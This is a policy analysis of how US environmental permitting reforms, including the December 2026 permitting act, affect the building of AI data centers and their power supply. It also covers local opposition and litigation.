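The best-known example is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, belonging to Elon Musk's AI company xAI. A photograph in FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan* shows gas turbines at the site in April 2025. The county health department did not issue an air permit for turbines there until July 2025, and it covered only 15. xAI maintained that temporary turbines needed no permit, but opponents disagreed. Either way, the permit did not delay the power supply, because the turbines were already there. A faster NEPA review would also have made no difference, because this was a local permit under the Clean Air Act.

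In Louisiana, opponents are fighting proposed gas plants that would power a Meta data center. Tony Mendoza, a Sierra Club attorney involved in the legal challenge, told Bloomberg that the case relies heavily on state laws and that the 2026 permitting act would do nothing to stop such campaigns. Mendoza has an interest in sounding undeterred, but a federal law that shortens NEPA reviews and limits suits over them does not remove claims under Louisiana law.

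Reformers can answer that slow grid connections are one cause of this pollution. A company that could connect to a well-supplied grid within two years would have less reason to run its own turbines. Josh T. Smith of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors faster building, told FedScoop that the environmental harm from the AI Action Plan would probably be short-term. He also wanted the plan to do more for off-grid data centers, so not every reformer sees on-site power as a failure.

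The reply is persuasive about why developers choose gas, since a five-year wait is a strong reason to avoid the grid. It is less persuasive as a case against environmental review, because most of the wait comes from connection studies, grid upgrades and equipment. It mainly supports changing how utilities connect plants and how governments approve long transmission lines. Faster connections would not necessarily produce a clean grid. In the first half of 2026, gas capacity in the connection queues rose by 23 percent while solar fell by almost 5 percent, although solar still had more than twice as much capacity waiting.

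### Local opposition

Building a private gas plant to avoid relying on the grid can give neighbors something else to oppose. Data Center Watch, a monitoring project run by the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, found that projects with their own power supply were likely to attract additional opposition.

The group also publishes the most widely quoted count of contested projects. It reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 106 data centers, worth about $198 billion, in the first half of 2026. Its quarterly dollar amounts add up to that total, but its quarterly project counts add up to 120. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first quarter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the group's second-quarter figures as 45 projects and $68 billion.

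The group's definitions matter more than this discrepancy. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, describes a search of local news, government filings, petitions and social media. A project is "blocked" if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition. It is "delayed" if its timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. A similar proposal at a nearby site counts as a new project, so the original can still count as "blocked" if the developer moves a few miles away.

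That rule greatly affected the first report's total. Of the $18 billion in blocked projects, $14 billion was a single Arizona development that the company Tract withdrew in May 2024. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project in the same area, with the mayor's support. The delayed projects included a $750 million campus in Fort Worth, Texas, whose zoning the city council had approved two months after a commission voted against it. Data Center Watch warns that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since power, regulation and the market also play a part.

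A stricter count by Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, includes only cancellations that it attributes to community opposition. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this count still rose, from seven in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 in the third quarter of 2026. Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion. Local governments formally denied seven of them and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). The count doesn't measure how many projects were canceled for lack of power or customers.

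The most valuable delayed project in Data Center Watch's first report was the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, a $24.7 billion plan by QTS and Compass Datacenters. Activist groups filed at least three lawsuits. In October 2024, a county judge dismissed one that challenged the rezoning, and the plaintiffs appealed. S&P Global (2026) reported that QTS abandoned the 2,100-acre plan in July 2026 after further protests and legal challenges. The rezoning was a county decision, which NEPA does not govern.

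Opponents have since moved from fighting single projects to seeking general rules. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centers, for up to a year. Lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bans or delays by then, but six of those bills failed and a governor vetoed another. In the November elections, voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions, as AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) describes. Liu and colleagues put the total at more than 40 local measures, at least 17 of them complete bans. Nobody yet knows how much capacity these measures will keep from being built, because a town that bans data centers may never have attracted one and a developer turned away from one county may build in the next.

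Polls suggest that projects may face opposition in the next county too. In a Pew Research Center survey of September 2026, about three in five Americans said they would not want a new data center in their community. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71 percent would oppose one near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. The two polls asked different questions, so the gap between their results means little, but the rise in Heatmap's own figure is hard to dismiss. A survey described by Fortune (2026) found that only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center. That may be because few Americans do, and residents can reasonably object to a project before it is built.

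Developers have started to change their approach. Amazon stopped circulating nondisclosure agreements about pending projects, which had given the industry a reputation for secrecy. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects companies to offer more benefits that residents can see, such as paved roads, a school or improvements to the local hospital.

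## What changing the law has done so far

In 2023 Congress set deadlines for NEPA reviews. In 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the scope of those reviews, and the White House withdrew the regulations that had governed them since 1978. Some federal reviews have become much shorter, but it is hard to find a data center that opened earlier as a result. The broadest change, a permitting act that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, is too new to have affected any project.

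### Deadlines, deference and withdrawn regulations

The 2023 amendments, part of a law that raised the federal debt limit, gave agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish an impact statement. They also capped most assessments at 75 pages and most impact statements at 150. An agency could extend a deadline after consulting the developer. If the agency missed a deadline, the developer could ask a court to set a new one.

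These deadlines can't explain most of the recent fall in review times, which came before the law passed in June 2023. The federal figures also end too early to test the deadlines properly. They run only through 2024, so they include reviews started under the new law only if those reviews finished within 19 months, and they leave out slower ones.

The Supreme Court's Seven County ruling of May 2025 concerned an 88-mile railway meant to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had canceled the approval because the impact statement, more than 3,600 pages long, included too little about oil drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other. The justices reversed that decision and told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail. They also said that courts need not cancel a project's approval over a flawed statement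 unless a better one might have changed the agency's decision. Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer's memo attacking the 2026 act, accepts that courts had already become far more reluctant to cancel permits over NEPA, especially after this ruling.

The White House regulations ended in April 2025, and each agency now follows its own procedures. The Interior Department went furthest, adopting emergency procedures that allow 14 days for an environmental assessment. In May 2025 it approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. An agency can evidently speed up its reviews without new legislation if it chooses to. But the department did not do the same for wind and solar projects, so review speed depended as much on its priorities as on its procedures.

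### The AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14318

The AI Action Plan proposed new categorical exclusions for data centers, wider use of FAST-41, a nationwide wetland permit and access to federal land. On July 23, 2025, the day the White House published the plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to carry out much of it. The order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the plants, lines and pipelines that supply them. A project qualifies for faster treatment, but not for an exemption from NEPA, if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand. Several federal departments can also designate other projects as qualifying.

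The order directed agencies to find existing categorical exclusions that could cover data centers and to propose new ones. It also set a presumption that federal loans or grants worth less than half of a project's cost do not trigger NEPA. Neither step helps the many data centers that never needed a NEPA review. FAST-41 is also limited because it leaves every permit requirement in place.

The plan called for a wetland permit that developers could use without notifying the Army Corps of Engineers in advance. The Corps made a smaller change in January 2026, adding data centers by name to an existing general permit for commercial buildings. That permit still limits each project to half an acre of lost wetland or stream. Streamlined wetland permits have the clearest record of use by data centers, but the E&E News count of them starts 18 months before the order, and commercial buildings could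 already use the general permit. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on protected waters probably had a larger effect.

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A developer there still needs a lease, a power supply and a NEPA review. By late 2026 there had hardly been time to learn whether building on federal land is faster than building on private land, because a large data center takes up to two years to build.

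### How the 2026 permitting act passed

The House acted first, passing the SPEED Act by 221 to 196 on December 18, 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025) reported. Eleven Democrats voted for it, according to AM 590 The Answer's *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews*. The bill, which dealt mainly with NEPA, would have shortened the time allowed for filing lawsuits, limited the study of downstream effects and stopped agencies from delaying a decision to wait for new research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bill advances in House to lift restrictions on energy and infrastructure projects*. A late amendment would have let the administration keep blocking some offshore wind projects, and the American Clean Power Association, which represents wind developers, withdrew its support.

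Two Republican senators, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, and two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, introduced a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on September 30, 2026. It kept the SPEED Act's approach to lawsuits and added provisions on power lines, grid costs, water permits, endangered species and historic preservation. The Senate put the text into a tax bill that the House had already passed, so the law also exempts some damages for sexual abuse from income tax.

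The Senate approved the permitting package by 62 to 33 on November 19. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, counted 15 Democrats in favor and two Republicans against. The House followed on December 1 by 249 to 176. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) reported that 202 Republicans voted in favor. The other 47 votes were far more than the SPEED Act had attracted from outside the party.

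The bill divided environmental groups. The climate group Evergreen Action backed it in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), whose title continues "Not a Pro Data Center Bill". Treisman (2026) reported for NPR, in *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill*, that environmental, preservation, public health and tribal groups urged the House to improve or reject it.

Much of the published analysis describes drafts, so accounts from October and early November may not match the law. The House accepted the Senate's text unchanged, so analysis of the version that passed on November 19 applies to the law itself. LegiList's *HR 2347* (2025), a record of the bill, reproduces an official summary of the final version, which confirms the main changes: fewer federal actions trigger NEPA, more types of project are exempt, and federal regulators gain power over transmission.

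### Faster reviews

The act keeps the one-year and two-year deadlines and puts more pressure on agencies to meet them. Under the October bill, as Bookbinder describes it, a developer could enforce each step in court. Senior officials responsible for a late review would have to spend at least half their working week fixing it, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until it was done. Bookbinder doubts these penalties are constitutional. The travel rule was still in the bill in early November, when *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, from Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees (ENR and EPW), clarified how it applies to the Army Corps.

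Agencies also get more ways to avoid a long review. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill as introduced let agencies combine several categorical exclusions for one project and accept an equivalent state or tribal review in place of their own. The November changes let them reuse an analysis of a similar project, which is close to what Anthropic had asked for. Johansson (2026) writes in *BAAJA implementation* that agencies would have one year to decide on a permit if the application is complete and needs neither an assessment nor an impact statement.

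Bookbinder objects that state reviews don't have to meet any standard of adequacy, and that a shorter process gives environmental groups less time to organize and inform the public. The second objection also describes how opposition causes delay, so its weight depends on whether the project is worth opposing. If agencies are slow because they lack staff, penalties alone won't make them faster. The bill's drafters seem to have recognized this, since they included a permitting fund and hiring provisions.

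### New limits on lawsuits

The act gives opponents 150 days to sue over a NEPA review, where they previously had up to six years. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) calls this the law's "sharpest single change". Bookbinder, who opposes nearly everything else in the NEPA title, considers the shorter deadline a minor problem. He says people who took part in a review need far less than 150 days to decide whether to sue, and usually file quickly. Opponents of interstate gas pipelines already had only 60 days after the federal energy regulator's final ruling. The change mainly helps lenders, who will know within five months whether a NEPA suit is coming.

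The limit applies to every suit filed from December 3 onward. Read literally, it also bars new NEPA suits over approvals from before early July 2026, even though opponents of those projects had been entitled to expect that they would have years to sue. Courts may have to decide whether Congress intended this.

The change in remedy matters more. Suppose opponents of a pipeline prove that the impact statement ignored a shorter route. Until December 3, a judge could cancel the approval, and construction would stop while the agency did a new study and decided again. Now the judge can only send the study back to the agency for correction, and the company can keep building. The pipeline may be built along the longer route before the agency has examined the shorter one. Judges also can't order a temporary halt based on a NEPA violation alone.

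Writing for Earthjustice, Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that NEPA becomes "virtually impossible to enforce" without real remedies. Bookbinder worries that agencies will write careless reviews, a concern critics had already raised about the SPEED Act.

The best reply comes from a memo that C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that supported the bill, commissioned from the law firm Arnold & Porter and sent to Congress. The memo examines the enacted text and concludes that, with some exceptions, courts keep their usual powers when an approval violates the statute that governs the permit itself. Agencies will still want a sound NEPA analysis to defend against those claims. This is reassuring where another statute covers the harm. But NEPA's distinct purpose is to make agencies consider harms and alternatives that no other statute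 addresses, and the critics are right that little enforcement of that duty remains.

Only people who raised an issue during the public comment period can now sue over it, and they must show "direct harm". The act doesn't define that term, so judges will decide how many people the requirement shuts out. The comment rule applies to projects whose comment period falls after the signing. R Street, a free-market think tank, called a similar rule in the SPEED Act significant because agencies often don't know which effects a court will expect them to have studied, and comments would tell them in time. Bookbinder answers that an agency has that notice once anyone raises an issue, so there is no need to stop other people from suing over it. That answer is persuasive, and the rule will be hardest on residents who hear about a project late. In *Legal Scholars Raise New Alarms About BAAJA*, Camacho (2026)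 also counted community input among the things the bill would damage.

NEPA suits now go straight to appeals courts, which removes one stage. Joule Post reports that the court for the project's own region will hear them. According to the Senate Democrats' list, however, cases about projects under the Natural Gas Act or the Federal Power Act go to the appeals court in Washington, D.C. Those laws cover interstate pipelines and federally approved power lines, which are the parts of a data center's supply most likely to need a long review. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* cautioned that skipping the lower court may not produce faster results.

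Wind and solar projects that faced a lawsuit took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the rest, according to a study by Fraas and colleagues cited by Joule Post. The 15-month difference is a rough ceiling on the time the act could save. The actual saving is likely to be smaller, because opponents tend to sue over difficult projects, which would have been slower anyway, and they can still sue under other laws.

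### Protection for issued permits

Developers also fear losing a permit after a change of administration. President Biden revoked the border permit for the Keystone XL oil pipeline in 2021, and in August 2025 the Trump administration halted Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) describes this kind of "political abuse" as a threat to all infrastructure.

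Section 1401 of the act bars agencies from revoking or changing a permit in ways that would "interfere with or prevent" a project's construction or normal operation. As introduced, the section covered permits already in force on September 16, 2026. Bookbinder considers it the most dangerous part of the bill. He reads it to mean that the government could never make a project's permits more protective, whatever changed, and could hardly enforce even the existing terms. Seventeen state attorneys general warned on November 9 that the section would force future administrations to keep unlawful permits in place.

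Arnold & Porter replies in a memo that the section exempts court orders and any action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation". The firm reads that exemption as covering new environmental rules that apply to everyone, and it thinks routine inspections and most penalties fall outside the ban even without the exemption. If courts agree, Bookbinder's worst fears are misplaced. But a broad exemption also weakens the promise to developers, because a hostile administration will nearly always claim to be acting under some law. Courts will have to decide whether the section gives investors complete certainty or leaves regulators free, because it can't do both.

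States also lose some of their power to block federally permitted projects. Under the Clean Water Act, a state can block one by refusing to certify that it meets water quality standards, as New York did with the Constitution gas pipeline in 2016. A refusal now requires "clear and convincing evidence", and states have nine months to decide on certain gas and transmission projects. Arnold & Porter concludes that the evidence standard will make a real difference but is "by no means insurmountable".

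### Power lines and who pays for them

Of the act's provisions, those on transmission most directly address the delays that data centers face. The act expands the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) "backstop" power to issue construction permits for certain interstate lines, a power until now confined to designated areas. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, a near-final draft, has sections on regional planning, replacing the wires of existing lines and speeding up interconnection. It also prohibits rights of first refusal, which let the local utility claim a new line before competitors can bid to build it.

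Even Bookbinder, a fierce critic, says the bill "significantly improves" federal transmission policy. Supporters agree, and that agreement is better evidence than either side's praise for its own proposals. The benefits will still take years. *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* (McCarthy, 2026) points out that FERC must first decide how to prioritize its new workload. Developers then have to plan, finance and build the lines.

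The act also directs FERC to make large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Utilities would charge them more for transmission and use the money to lower other customers' charges. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that data centers would pay $55 billion in transmission costs, $35 billion more than under current policy. Heinrich's office said the estimate covers ten years. The study assessed the bill as introduced and had support from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization.

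Charging data centers won't speed up grid connections. It might soften local opposition by protecting household bills, or it might lead more developers to use on-site gas plants to avoid the charge.

Congress may soon narrow this rule. On the day Trump signed the act, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, by unanimous consent. The bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or similar services, according to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson 2026), a post on the climate politics site Hill Heat. Johnson quotes an Earthjustice analysis that the exemption could extend to all cloud computing and to AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Earthjustice calls the effect uncertain, but if the exemption does extend that far, it would cover much of the demand the rule was meant to reach.

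### The $1.5 trillion estimate

The administration projects that the act will bring $1.5 trillion in investment, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). In *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Would Help America Build Faster*, the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for the heads of large companies, had already given the same figure for potential investment "held back by permitting delays" and described more than 650 major projects as stuck in the federal queue. It is unclear whether the administration took its figure from the Roundtable.

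If the number is the value of projects awaiting permits, it is far more than the act can add. Many of those projects would go ahead without the act. If the act lets a $1 billion plant open in 2029 instead of 2030, the country gains a year's use of the plant, not an extra $1 billion of investment. Other projects lack customers, equipment or a grid connection and would not be built even with every permit.

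According to independent modeling that C2ES Action cites and helped commission, the bill would increase clean energy investment, lower household electricity prices and cut power plant emissions. These claims are more specific than the $1.5 trillion figure, but C2ES Action supports the bill, and the bill's effects would depend on how agencies and courts apply it.

### What happens next

The changes to NEPA took effect at signing, but agencies still have to write procedures for applying them. The dates below for data standards, agency plans and digital tools are counted from December 3, using the deadlines in the bill as introduced.

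| Date | Next step |
|---|---|
| About December 8, 2026 | House vote on S. 5848, which needs a two-thirds majority |
| February 1, 2027 | Standards for the data that agencies keep on permits |
| March 3, 2027 | Agencies' plans for meeting the new requirements |
| June 1, 2027 | Revised NEPA procedures at every agency; basic digital permitting tools |

The law's effect on lawsuits could be visible first, because the 150-day limit for suing over an approval issued on the day of signing runs out in early May 2027. Its effect on construction will take much longer to see. An agency that began an impact statement on December 3, 2026, and used its full two years would finish in December 2028. Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts in operation by 2028.
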